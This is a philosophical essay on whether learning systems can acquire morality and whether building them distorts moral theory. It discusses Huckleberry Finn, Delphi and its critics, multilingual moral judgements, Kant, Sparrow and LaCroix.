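Suppose the four-year-old wants a boy's toy, the teacher has said that hitting is fine today, and she still doesn't hit him. She may be afraid that her mother will hear about it, or dislike the noise he makes when he cries. She may not want him to be hurt, or she may think that hitting is simply wrong. If she is afraid of her mother, she is like Kant's shopkeeper. Kant would credit her only if she held back because hitting is wrong. But hitting is wrong mainly because it hurts, so a girl who holds back because it would hurt the boy is acting for the right reason, even if she has never thought about duty.

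The interview can't separate these motives because researchers ask her what she thinks, not what she would do. To find out why she acts, they would have to remove one motive at a time. Daniel Batson and colleagues did something like this with adults in 1981. Participants watched a woman apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some could leave instead, which would have ended their own discomfort. Those who felt little empathy usually left, while those who felt a lot mostly offered to take the shocks.

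An experimenter could give a child a much milder version of the same choice by letting her either help a crying boy or go and play where she can't hear him. A robot that has learned to avoid making people cry could also face the choice if it could switch off its microphone.

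## Whether what is learned is thereby right

A girl who holds back from hitting because it would hurt has usually learned from adults that hurting people matters. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, set before the American Civil War, Huckleberry Finn has learned worse morals from the adults around him, who taught him that helping a slave escape is theft. As he travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson, Huck feels guilty because she never did him any harm. He writes a letter telling her where Jim is, but tears it up when he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, even though he expects to go to hell for it.

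A learner that fitted Huck's upbringing perfectly would have sent the letter. A psychologist might explain exactly how it came to think this was right without showing that it was right. The explanation may even count against the belief. Huck's neighbours would have taught him that Jim was property whether or not one person can own another, so his believing it is no evidence that it is true. But a belief learned this way can still be correct, as when a girl learns from her mother that hitting is wrong.

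Developers usually train a learner to fit its data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give a common measure of how badly it fits. If $s_n$ is a situation and $j_n$ is somebody's judgement of it, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_n \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Suppose 95 of every 100 people in Huck's town say that helping Jim is wrong. A learner that gives this answer a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.2 per person, the lowest possible, while one that gives it a probability of 0.05 has an average loss of about 2.8. Training would therefore push the second learner towards the first, although the second is right. Good fit is a sign of moral competence only if the people who supplied the judgements were right, and no one can tell from the fit whether they were.

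Philosophers disagree about how much competence Huck has. Jonathan Bennett argued in 1974 that Huck's sympathy simply overrides his bad morality. Nomy Arpaly later argued that Huck acts as he does because he has come to see Jim as a person. If she is right, Huck acts for the reason that makes his act right, even though he believes the act is wrong. Asking him whether people should help slaves escape would not reveal this.

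### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe Delphi, a language model they trained further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They call this collection a moral textbook. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and paid online workers supplied the judgements. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

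Delphi's verdicts matched the workers' on 92.8% of the examples left out of its training. GPT-3, without this training, matched them on 60.2%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the workers, so even a perfect score would show only that Delphi had learned what they think.

Some of Delphi's failures are strange. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 pm and rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but as okay "if others don't see it", and it accepted genocide if it creates jobs. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist answers from it, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. People share some of Delphi's prejudices, but hardly anyone would judge drumming differently at 12:30 than at 12:15. This is evidence that Delphi doesn't reach its verdicts as people do, even when its verdicts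 match theirs.

Delphi's developers made more modest claims about it over time. Talat and colleagues quote the first version of the 2021 paper, which called Delphi "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" and credited it with strong moral reasoning. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe a system that predicts the judgements of American participants, most of them educated and white. They say it isn't ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions, though they are hopeful that machines can learn widely shared moral views.

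The 2025 paper also explains why the training data mix moral rules with conventional ones, citing psychologists who think there is no coherent distinction between the two. Mixing them is defensible for predicting verdicts, but it makes Delphi's overall accuracy a poor guide to whether it could match the four-year-old.

### Reporting a judgement and making one

Talat and colleagues object to the task itself and think more accuracy wouldn't help. They argue that the data mix several kinds of "should". For example, Delphi rates drinking soy milk as bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. They also argue that a sentence leaves out most of the context in which people judge.

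Their main objection is that Delphi can't be merely descriptive. A survey reports that most people think something is wrong, whereas Delphi's output is "It's wrong", which is guidance on what to avoid. Jiang and colleagues reply, in a revision of the 2021 paper, that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has done so since 1981. The reply accurately describes their intention, but Delphi would be more like the survey if its answers took the form "Most of our workers would call this wrong."

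Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. When people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have a single answer that anyone can check in this way. Jiang and colleagues answer that someone who believes in objective moral truth could treat moral judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, but they don't commit themselves to this view.

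Even if there is a moral truth, averaging finds it only under a condition that often fails. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $b$ an error that everyone shares, and $\varepsilon_i$ the rest of person $i$'s error. The average of $n$ judgements is then

$$\bar{x} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i$$

If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, the last term shrinks as more people judge, but $b$ stays the same. In Huck's town $b$ is large, and asking more people like his neighbours wouldn't reduce it. Jiang and colleagues accept that shared prejudice is a problem for their method.

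The dispute matters less if the machine is a scientific model. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare two kinds of machine that make moral judgements. One, like a microscope, would detect what is really right and wrong. The other, like a weather model, would simulate how people judge, including their mistakes. A model of moral development belongs to the second kind, so a good simulation of Huck's town should contain many learners who would send the letter, and nobody should use it to find out what is right.

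### One case in several languages

Delphi's training judgements came mostly from one country. Language models that learn from text in many languages might instead learn the morality of each community. Farid, Lin and colleagues tested this in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) with 13 language models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. When the models judged translations of the same case, their verdicts often changed with the language.

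One test compared the models' judgements with those collected from speakers of each language, so translation couldn't explain the differences in scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models had learned each community's morality equally well, the scores should have been much closer. The models may also have scored lower in some languages because they understand them less well, which wouldn't be a moral difference.

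The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify one model's explanations. The most common kind of reasoning was about overall consequences in five languages and about duty in Hindi. So the model doesn't seem to switch to a different moral outlook with each language.

If a model's verdict on an act is "permissible" when the question is in English and "forbidden" when it is in Arabic, at least one verdict is wrong, unless the language indicates something relevant about where the act takes place. Both verdicts came from the same training, so a verdict isn't right just because training produced it. People's moral judgments can also change with the language. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train from killing five others when they read the dilemma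 in a foreign language.

### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, think that learning from people's behaviour has a flaw that better data can't remove. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training data describe what people do and what they judge to be right.
2. No description, by itself, entails what anyone ought to do.
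3. A system that learns only from such data has nothing else to base its verdicts on.
4. So it has no grounds for its verdicts.

Kim and colleagues give this example of the fallacy: "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical." One could repair such an argument by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that most people cheat a little, and that people don't even want all the values they observe in one another. They prefer to base a machine's ethics on principles and use observation only for facts. They point out that a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right from polite pedestrians would learn to jostle on a crowded New York street.

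Premise 2 is widely accepted, though some philosophers reject it. But the argument seems to apply to children as well. Everything a four-year-old has heard and seen is also a fact about what people say and do. If premise 3 is true of a machine, it is hard to see how the child could have grounds for saying that hitting is wrong.

Kim and colleagues could answer that she also has sympathy, and knows what pain is like. But "It hurts him" is another description, and by premise 2 it doesn't entail that she ought to stop. She also needs to accept that hurting people is wrong. What adults said may have led her to accept this, but she doesn't deduce it from the fact that they said it. She condemns a blow because it hurts, and her upbringing explains why she treats that as a reason.

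The same could be true of a machine. Training might cause it to treat pain as a reason against an act, and pain would then be the basis of its verdict, which makes premise 3 false. The argument can't settle whether any existing system works this way, because that depends on the system's internal workings. It does show that nobody can defend a verdict just by pointing out that it fits the training data.

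Training data also include people's complaints about how things are. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi would agree that 213 kinds of people have each of 38 human rights. It failed to agree with 1.3% of statements like "poor people have the right to own property", but with only 0.2% when "have" was changed to "should have". So Delphi had learned some of the difference between how people describe the world and how they want it to be.

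Anchoring doesn't avoid the need for moral judgement either. One of Kim and colleagues' principles is that you may act on your reasons only if you can rationally believe that everyone with those reasons could act on them too. This rules out stealing a watch because you want one and could get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole one, shops would install security and nobody would get away with it. But the principle also rules out playing tennis at ten on Sundays because the courts are empty then, since they would be full if everyone with that reason did the same. Playing tennis then isn't wrong, so most people would conclude that the principle needs amending, and they would be relying on a moral judgement about the case to correct it.

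### Learners that correct their teachers

John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of adjusting principles and judgements to each other. For example, the case of the tennis player gives us a reason to change a principle, while a principle of equal treatment may give us a reason to give up a judgement we grew up with.

Jiang and colleagues use this idea to answer another objection from Talat and colleagues, that a collection of conflicting judgements can't support a consistent ethics. They reply that moral philosophers usually start from conflicting judgements, and that the method exists to sort them out. That is a fair answer, but they admit that Delphi itself doesn't do this.

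DelphiHybrid, a later version of Delphi, weighs verdicts on particular cases against general moral rules. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on these and on paraphrases, adds verdicts from ten rules such as "Do not kill", and looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged questions designed to make it err, and 2% worse on ordinary ones. A rule can be overridden in a particular case, but DelphiHybrid doesn't revise the rules afterwards, so the adjustment between rules and verdicts is incomplete.

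In the interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Railton argues that ethics can't be a matter of sampling opinion. Average opinion two or three hundred years ago was very different, and we think that some of the change since then was improvement. A machine that learns ethics should therefore be able to criticise and correct what it learns. Railton also argues that the commands of an all-powerful and all-knowing being wouldn't be moral just because of its power and knowledge, since such a being could be malevolent.

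Railton thinks children become able to criticize what they are taught as they come to understand causes, other minds and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a girl's family teaches her that hurting people is wrong and that teasing is harmless fun. If she sees that a boy cries because of the teasing, and that he would have been happy without it, she can use the first lesson to reject the second without being given a new moral principle. Railton answers doubts that such criticism ever yields moral knowledge by arguing that nobody can prove from nothing that we have scientific knowledge either. In both cases we can only examine how well our methods of criticism work.

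This is persuasive about the girl, but less so about a community whose errors support one another. A slaveholder might believe that all people deserve freedom and that Jim isn't fully a person, and see no contradiction. To change his mind, someone has to present evidence about Jim, and he has to be willing to look at it. Reflective equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee truth, though a learner that never compares its judgements is even less likely to find its mistakes.

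### What would explain dissent and reform

Talat and colleagues give the abolition of slavery as an example of moral change that came through disagreement. They doubt that a system averaging existing judgements allows for such change. At most, the system could follow the change once enough people had changed their minds.

To explain dissent, a model would have to start with a learner whose teachers nearly all approve of a practice and end with the learner condemning it. The dissent has to depend on what is wrong with the practice, since a learner that merely forgets a tenth of its lessons will also disagree with its teachers. To test this, a modeller could raise learners in a simulated town that approves equally strongly of two customs, one that hurts a minority and one that hurts nobody. If the model explains dissent, the learners should come to reject the first custom much more often than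 the second.

Most of the learners should still conform, because most people in a town like Huck's did. The model should also predict who dissents. Huck dissented after spending weeks alone with Jim, so a modeller could vary how much time learners spend with the people the custom hurts.

The choice of whose judgements to include also matters. Jim never thought he ought to be a slave. He plans to buy his wife and then work to buy their two children, and if their owner won't sell them, to get an abolitionist to steal them, which shocks Huck. A data set that left out people like Jim would make abolition look like a new idea. If his judgement is in the data, the modeller instead has to explain how other people come to take it seriously.

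Reform requires more than dissent, because other people have to change their minds too. Huck tells hardly anyone what he has done, and he never decides that slavery is wrong. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program would resolve his conflict by giving more weight to outsiders, but in the novel he keeps his principles and concludes that he is wicked. A model of reform would need learners who revise the principle, give others a reason to do the same, and sometimes persuade them.

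A modeller who describes such a change as reform relies on her own moral judgement, because the same process can make people worse. For example, a boy whose parents taught him to be kind to everyone may grow fond of friends who bully, and adjust his principles to suit them.

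## Whether building ethics around learning systems distorts moral theory

Moral theories can change for the worse, just as people's morals can. People distort a moral theory when they change it for reasons other than evidence or arguments about morality, such as making it easier to program.

Suppose an engineer wants a nursery robot to treat hurting people as wrong. The robot can't detect pain, so she programs it to avoid making anyone cry. If she knows that crying only stands in for pain, this is a harmless simplification that leaves the theory unchanged. Philosophers who worked with such robots would distort the theory if they came to think that hitting is wrong because it makes people cry. They would make a discovery if the work gave them a good reason to change their minds, for instance by showing that two of their principles conflict.

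Distortion is defined by the reasons for changing a theory, so a distorted theory might still be true by luck. Some programming difficulties, such as endless calculation, are good reasons to change a theory because people face them too. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) examines how computation both enables and limits ethical decisions. A useful check is whether the reason for a change would persuade someone with no interest in building learning systems.

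Choosing a theory because it is easy to program doesn't in itself distort moral theory. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, calls a rule-based theory a good candidate for machine ethics because "rules are computationally tractable". *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) describes a machine that would test whether the principle behind an act is consistent, then class the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Tractability is a reason to use Kant's theory in a machine, but not to think the theory is right. People would distort the theory if they mistook the part a machine can run for the whole of Kant's ethics, which also requires a good will.

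### Conscience and the Moral Turing Test

The philosopher Anthony Beavers fears that machine ethics could do this to morality as a whole. In outline, *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* argues:

1. Builders need theories they can implement, so they discard the others.
2. They judge a machine by what it does, as the Moral Turing Test does.
3. A machine can do well on such a test without interiority, the inner side of moral life, which includes conscience and a sense of responsibility.
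4. So interiority comes to look like one way of being moral and no longer like a requirement.
5. Once people accept this, being responsible for a harm means only having caused it.

A girl who pushes a boy off a wall would then be responsible in the same sense as a gust of wind that blows him off. Beavers calls this ethical nihilism. According to White's *Autonomous Reboot*, Beavers considers avoiding it the "hard problem" of machine ethics and proposes to do so by rearranging traditional moral concepts.

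Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000. A machine could fail it by behaving too well, because the judge would realise that no person is so patient. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge picks the less moral of two agents, and the machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. The two versions can give different results. In the modified test mentioned earlier, people rated a language model's moral reasoning above other people's, but could still tell more often than chance which answers were the machine's.

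Neither version tests for conscience, but that is no reason to drop conscience from a moral theory. A spelling test checks only what children write, and nobody concludes from it that children needn't understand the words. So step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Beavers claims that people will take it anyway, and his evidence is how the meaning of "thinking" changed. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, he says that as scientists came to treat thinking as computation, they separated it from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom.

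That remark partly undermines his case, because it depends on readers still knowing what wisdom is. "Thinking" may have narrowed, but people kept other words for the meanings it lost. If "moral" narrowed in the same way, the damage would be limited as long as people still felt guilty, apologised and blamed one another.

Theorists can also have good reasons to drop an inner requirement for moral agency, such as consciousness. Jen Semler argues that an agent doesn't need consciousness to act, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons or to have moral understanding. On her view, an agent without consciousness could be morally responsible. She may be wrong, but she isn't distorting the concept of moral agency, because she argues from what it involves rather than from what engineers can build. Her view also separates being responsible for harm from merely causing it. The wind can cause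 harm, but it isn't responsible because it has none of these capacities.

### Whose problem it is

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that machine ethics begins with a mistake about what ethics is. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, and his main example is Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a philosopher who has argued for always doing what is best for the greatest number, though he has often favoured his own family. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

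Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a recommended garage decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, and if the advice turns out to be wrong they can tell themselves that they weren't at fault. Adam seems shallow, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision. Sparrow explains the difference like this:

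1. Anyone could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for him, but a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it.
2. The force of what someone says about a moral problem depends partly on the life that person has led.
3. A machine has no life that could give its words weight, and we can't make sense of its feeling remorse.
4. So a machine can neither face a moral problem nor advise on one with authority, and those who try to build ethics into machines have misunderstood ethics.

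Sparrow agrees that it is often wise to ask for moral advice. He thinks the most valuable adviser is someone who has faced a similar choice, and that words that are profound coming from such a person can be banal when printed on a tea towel. If moral truths were like scientific ones, he adds, an ethics teacher could list the main ones on a short handout.

Adam's case is good evidence that he must make the decision himself, but weaker evidence than Sparrow wants that there is anything special about machines. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a panel of human ethicists and obeyed them without thinking. He could also have used the app as he might use a book, to find considerations he had missed, and Sparrow accepts that this can help.

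The claim about moral force also confuses whether a moral statement is true with how seriously people take it. A man may take "You hurt him" more or less seriously from a four-year-old than from his wife, but it is equally true from either. A speaker's life is evidence of how well they understand what they are saying, and it affects whether people listen, but it doesn't follow that it affects what is right. Sparrow himself holds that nobody can make a choice right just by approving of it. His more distinctive claim, taken from Gaita, is that thinking sentimentally or meanly is itself a way of going wrong, not merely a cause of wrong answers. If so, a machine that always gave the right verdict could still lack part of what we want from someone who is thinking about Zack.

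Treating ethics as impersonal doesn't necessarily distort it. Utilitarians argued for doing so long before computers existed, and a builder may be persuaded by their arguments. But if a builder treats ethics as impersonal only because the training data don't record who made each judgement, the reason concerns the data and not morality. Delphi's training, for example, treated the judgements of a worker who had just buried a parent exactly like those of one who had never thought about death. In a model of how children learn morality, this omission could matter even if Sparrow is wrong about ethics, because a child knows the people who correct her and may learn most from those she loves.

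### Rewards, labels and rules

Another charge concerns the form that moral instruction has to take before a machine can learn from it.

1. Training changes a learning system so as to raise or lower a number, such as its reward or its error on labelled cases.
2. Builders therefore have to express morality either as something to maximise or as a verdict on each case.
3. Much of morality has neither form. Keeping a promise to your sister isn't a matter of maximising the number of kept promises in the world, and the label "wrong" doesn't say whether someone should apologise or deserves forgiveness.
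4. So builders will prefer theories about maximising or about verdicts, whether or not these are the best theories.

In his 2020 article "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the problem of getting a machine to act on human values into a technical part, how to put values into it, and a normative part, what values to put in. He thinks the parts interact because some methods suit some values better than others, so engineers can't simply finish the technical part and let others choose the values afterwards. Reinforcement learning, for instance, fits well with theories such as utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much good as possible.

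A simple example shows how a reward can change a rule. Suppose a designer wants an agent never to push a man to his death to save other people, and gives it this reward, where $D$ is the number of deaths and $p$ is 1 if the agent pushes and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R = -D - 200\,p$$

With five people on the track, pushing scores −201 and refraining scores −5, so the agent refrains. With 300 people on the track, refraining scores −300, so the agent pushes. The designer wanted to prohibit pushing, but the penalty only prevents it until enough people are on the track, and a larger penalty would only raise that number.

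But the designer has another option. She can remove the forbidden acts first and let the agent choose the best of the rest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in P} R(a)$$

Here $P$ is the set of permitted acts. This agent never pushes, however many people are on the track. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, although it is still easiest to treat every wrong as a penalty. Thomas Donaldson and his co-authors go further. They use a formal logic to state principles from deontological ethics, which judges acts by more than their consequences, and derive propositions for testing whether a plan is acceptable.

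Builders haven't always favoured maximising. Powers preferred Kant because a computer can handle rules. *A moral companion* traces the assumption that ethical decisions follow logical rules to AI's origins in automated theorem proving, and before that to Leibniz, who hoped to settle moral questions by calculation. People who built machines out of logic tended to favour rules, and people who train them with rewards may now favour maximising. This makes their preferences look more suspicious, since morality presumably didn't change when the tools did. But these preferences concern what to build, so to show that moral theory has suffered, critics would have to point to philosophers who changed their views for the same reasons.

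### Aligned values and borrowed dilemmas

In research on aligning machines with human values, a machine's "values" usually means its objective function, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, thinks this way of talking overlooks language. He begins with cases in which one person acts for another. A mechanic may want to sell a car owner repairs that the car doesn't need, and he can do so because the owner knows less about cars. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, he could write a contract that prevented it. LaCroix's argument, slightly shortened, is this:

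1. Problems of this kind arise mainly because one party has information that the other lacks.
2. Getting a machine to act on our values is a problem of this kind.
3. Solving such a problem requires a way to pass on information, and more complex problems require a richer one.
4. Language is uniquely rich.
5. So aligning values in complex cases requires language.

According to LaCroix, language is so rich largely because the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how the speaker combines them. Someone can understand "cute dog" just by knowing which things are cute and which are dogs. The four-year-old's claim that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it is more complicated, because "even if" doesn't pick out a set of things. Penalising her for hitting would not convey this claim unless adults also had a teacher permit hitting and then penalised her for hitting with permission.

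Toddlers show concern for victims before they can follow a sentence with "even if" in it, so sharing some values doesn't require language. This is consistent with LaCroix's claim, which covers only robust alignment. A better objection is that the mechanic already has his aims, and the owner only needs to find out about them. A child acquires some of her values in conversation, as when her mother asks why it is all right to leave a slow boy out of a game. Language is then even more important than LaCroix's argument suggests, because people use it to work out their values as well as to report them. Engineers can reasonably use "value" as shorthand for an objective function, but moral philosophers who did the same would lose sight of how people work out their values in conversation.

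In "Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines", also from 2022, LaCroix objects to using trolley problems to test how well self-driving cars make decisions. Philosophers devise such dilemmas to find out which considerations matter, and they don't start with a set of correct answers. Anyone who turns a dilemma into a benchmark has to add those answers, for example from a survey or a favourite theory, so a high score shows only agreement with that source. It is a little like testing drivers with an optical illusion, from which psychologists can learn a lot about how people see, even though someone who isn't fooled by it may still drive badly.

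LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics. One might be to test whether a model, like most people, treats the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem differently, without deciding whether most people are right. Benchmarks would distort moral theory only if philosophers came to think of ethics as mainly the skill of answering dilemmas. That view would leave out other parts of moral competence, such as noticing that somebody is crying.

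### Whether Kant would permit a Kantian machine

In 2009 Ryan Tonkens complained that machine ethicists ask whether they can program a moral theory but never whether the theory allows them to build the machine. He argued that Kant's theory doesn't allow it. Kant thought moral agents are rational and free, and nobody may treat such an agent merely as a means.

As White presents the argument, people want artificial moral agents for human purposes, so if they created a free and rational one, they would be treating it merely as a means. They would also be hypocrites, because they would expect the machine to follow rules that forbade them to make it. And a machine that accepted Kant's moral law would have to find its own existence morally abhorrent. Engineers could avoid these problems by building a machine that can't disobey, but it wouldn't be free and so wouldn't be a Kantian agent.

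White replies that people who create such an agent in good conscience, and let it exist as an end in itself, don't break Kant's law. He also cites Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that Kant's law requires us to pursue moral ends, not specifically human ones, and that a moral agent's kind of body doesn't matter. Versenyi thought that people who could create moral robots and didn't would be neglecting one of their natural gifts.

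White is right that having a use for someone needn't mean treating them merely as a means. A couple may have a daughter partly because they need help on the farm, and they don't wrong her if they also raise her to choose her own life. But his reply doesn't help most people who want moral machines, because they want machines that do as they are told. Acting in good conscience isn't enough either, since Huck's conscience told him to send the letter. Versenyi's argument seems to prove too much, since it would also give anyone able to have children a duty to have them.

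Tonkens's argument shows what builders leave out when they adopt only the convenient part of a theory. They could build a machine that runs Kant's consistency test while ignoring what he said about treating agents as ends, which is harmless as long as nobody calls the result Kant's ethics.

### What builders have to spell out

Some machine ethicists think building machines improves moral theory. Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes how their attempts to build ethical machines have advanced their own understanding of ethics. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that their programme was meant partly to show that a computer can represent moral values and calculate with them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in 2006 that AI "makes philosophy honest". Programming a moral theory exposes its gaps, just as programming a theory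 of behaviour does.

For example, the Andersons' work on medical ethics began from W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, such as doing good and avoiding harm. Any of these duties may outweigh another, but Ross gave no procedure for deciding which one does. The Andersons gave a program four cases in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. From these cases and the answers ethicists agreed on, the program derived a general principle that the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

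This principle is precise enough to test for counterexamples, which is an advance on saying that duties sometimes conflict. But it is only as good as the four verdicts, because the program searched for a principle that fitted them.

*Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics* makes a similar case for rethinking human ethics. It discusses the philosopher Philippa Foot, who sympathised with the doctrine of double effect but accepted abortion in some cases where doctors could save either the mother or the child. Her version of the doctrine works only without absolute principles. The paper suggests that this may be a gain, since dogmatic people can use such principles to excuse their actions. It argues that if we wouldn't let a machine defend itself with sophistry, we shouldn't let people do so. A philosopher who had never thought about machines could accept this conclusion,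 because sophistry is a fault in anyone's reasoning.

Precision can also make a theory look better than it is. The Andersons write act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, as a sum over everyone affected:

$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum (\text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability})$$

The Andersons suggest measuring intensity on a scale such as −2 to 2. If a friend's betrayal is certain to hurt someone at −2 for three days, it counts for −6, the same as a toothache at −1 for six days. The formula shows that the theory requires such comparisons, but it doesn't show that they make sense. The Andersons prefer Ross's approach. They set aside virtue ethics, which asks what sort of person to be, because they were concerned only with what machines do. That limit is sensible for their project, but it would distort ethics if it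 were treated as a claim about the subject itself.

In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reviewed the reasons for building artificial moral agents, including the hope that doing so will help us understand human morality. They found the reasons unconvincing and asked machine ethicists for better ones. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in 2020 that people should ask which machines are appropriate, where and for what purpose, instead of arguing about all of them at once. That seems the better way to assess the claim that building these agents helps us understand morality. Researchers can derive a principle from cases of refused treatment using a computer and some agreed verdicts, without giving a machine any say over patients. A skeptic could add that a philosopher working carefully by hand might have found the same principle, in which case the benefit came from having to be exact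 and not from the machine.

### Guilt, narrow rules and virtue as reward

If a builder drops a moral theory's claim that wrongdoers ought to feel guilty because nobody knows how to program guilt, the builder distorts the theory. How hard guilt is to program has no bearing on whether wrongdoers ought to feel it, and studies of toddlers suggest that guilt helps children learn to keep rules. If researchers found many people who never felt guilty but reliably made amends and kept their promises, that would be evidence that people can behave well without guilt. Philosophers could still argue that guilt is the right response to having hurt somebody, even if it improves nobody's behaviour. A modeller who leaves guilt out of a program about how children sort rules makes a harmless simplification, unless she claims that guilt plays no part.

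People often infer narrow moral rules, which cover causing harm but not allowing it. This is a finding about learners, and what they infer depends on which examples they happened to see. A theorist who narrows the moral rule to match, and concludes that there is nothing wrong with walking past an injured child, therefore distorts moral theory. The finding might even be a reason to widen the rule. If we think leaving a child bleeding is less bad than cutting her only because adults mostly scold children for what they do rather than for what they fail to do, we should be less sure that we are right.

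Conventional rules are different because they depend partly on what people take them to be. Suppose everyone at a nursery school has inferred that children may not drop crusts on the floor but may walk past them. Then that may well be the rule, and someone who finds out what they have all inferred has discovered the rule.

Representing virtue as a reward function, roughly as the simulation of artificial virtuous agents did, is a harmless simplification for studying how honest or generous agents get on together. But it would be a distortion to conclude that honesty is just a disposition to earn that reward, because the designer chose the reward and could just as easily have chosen a selfish one.

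A philosopher can reach a similar view without distorting moral theory. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver argued that virtues are character traits that generally have good consequences. One of her reasons was that modest people seem to underrate themselves, so virtue can't always require knowledge. A critic might reply that modest people know how good they are but don't make much of it. The fact that her theory is easy to program would not be an objection to it.
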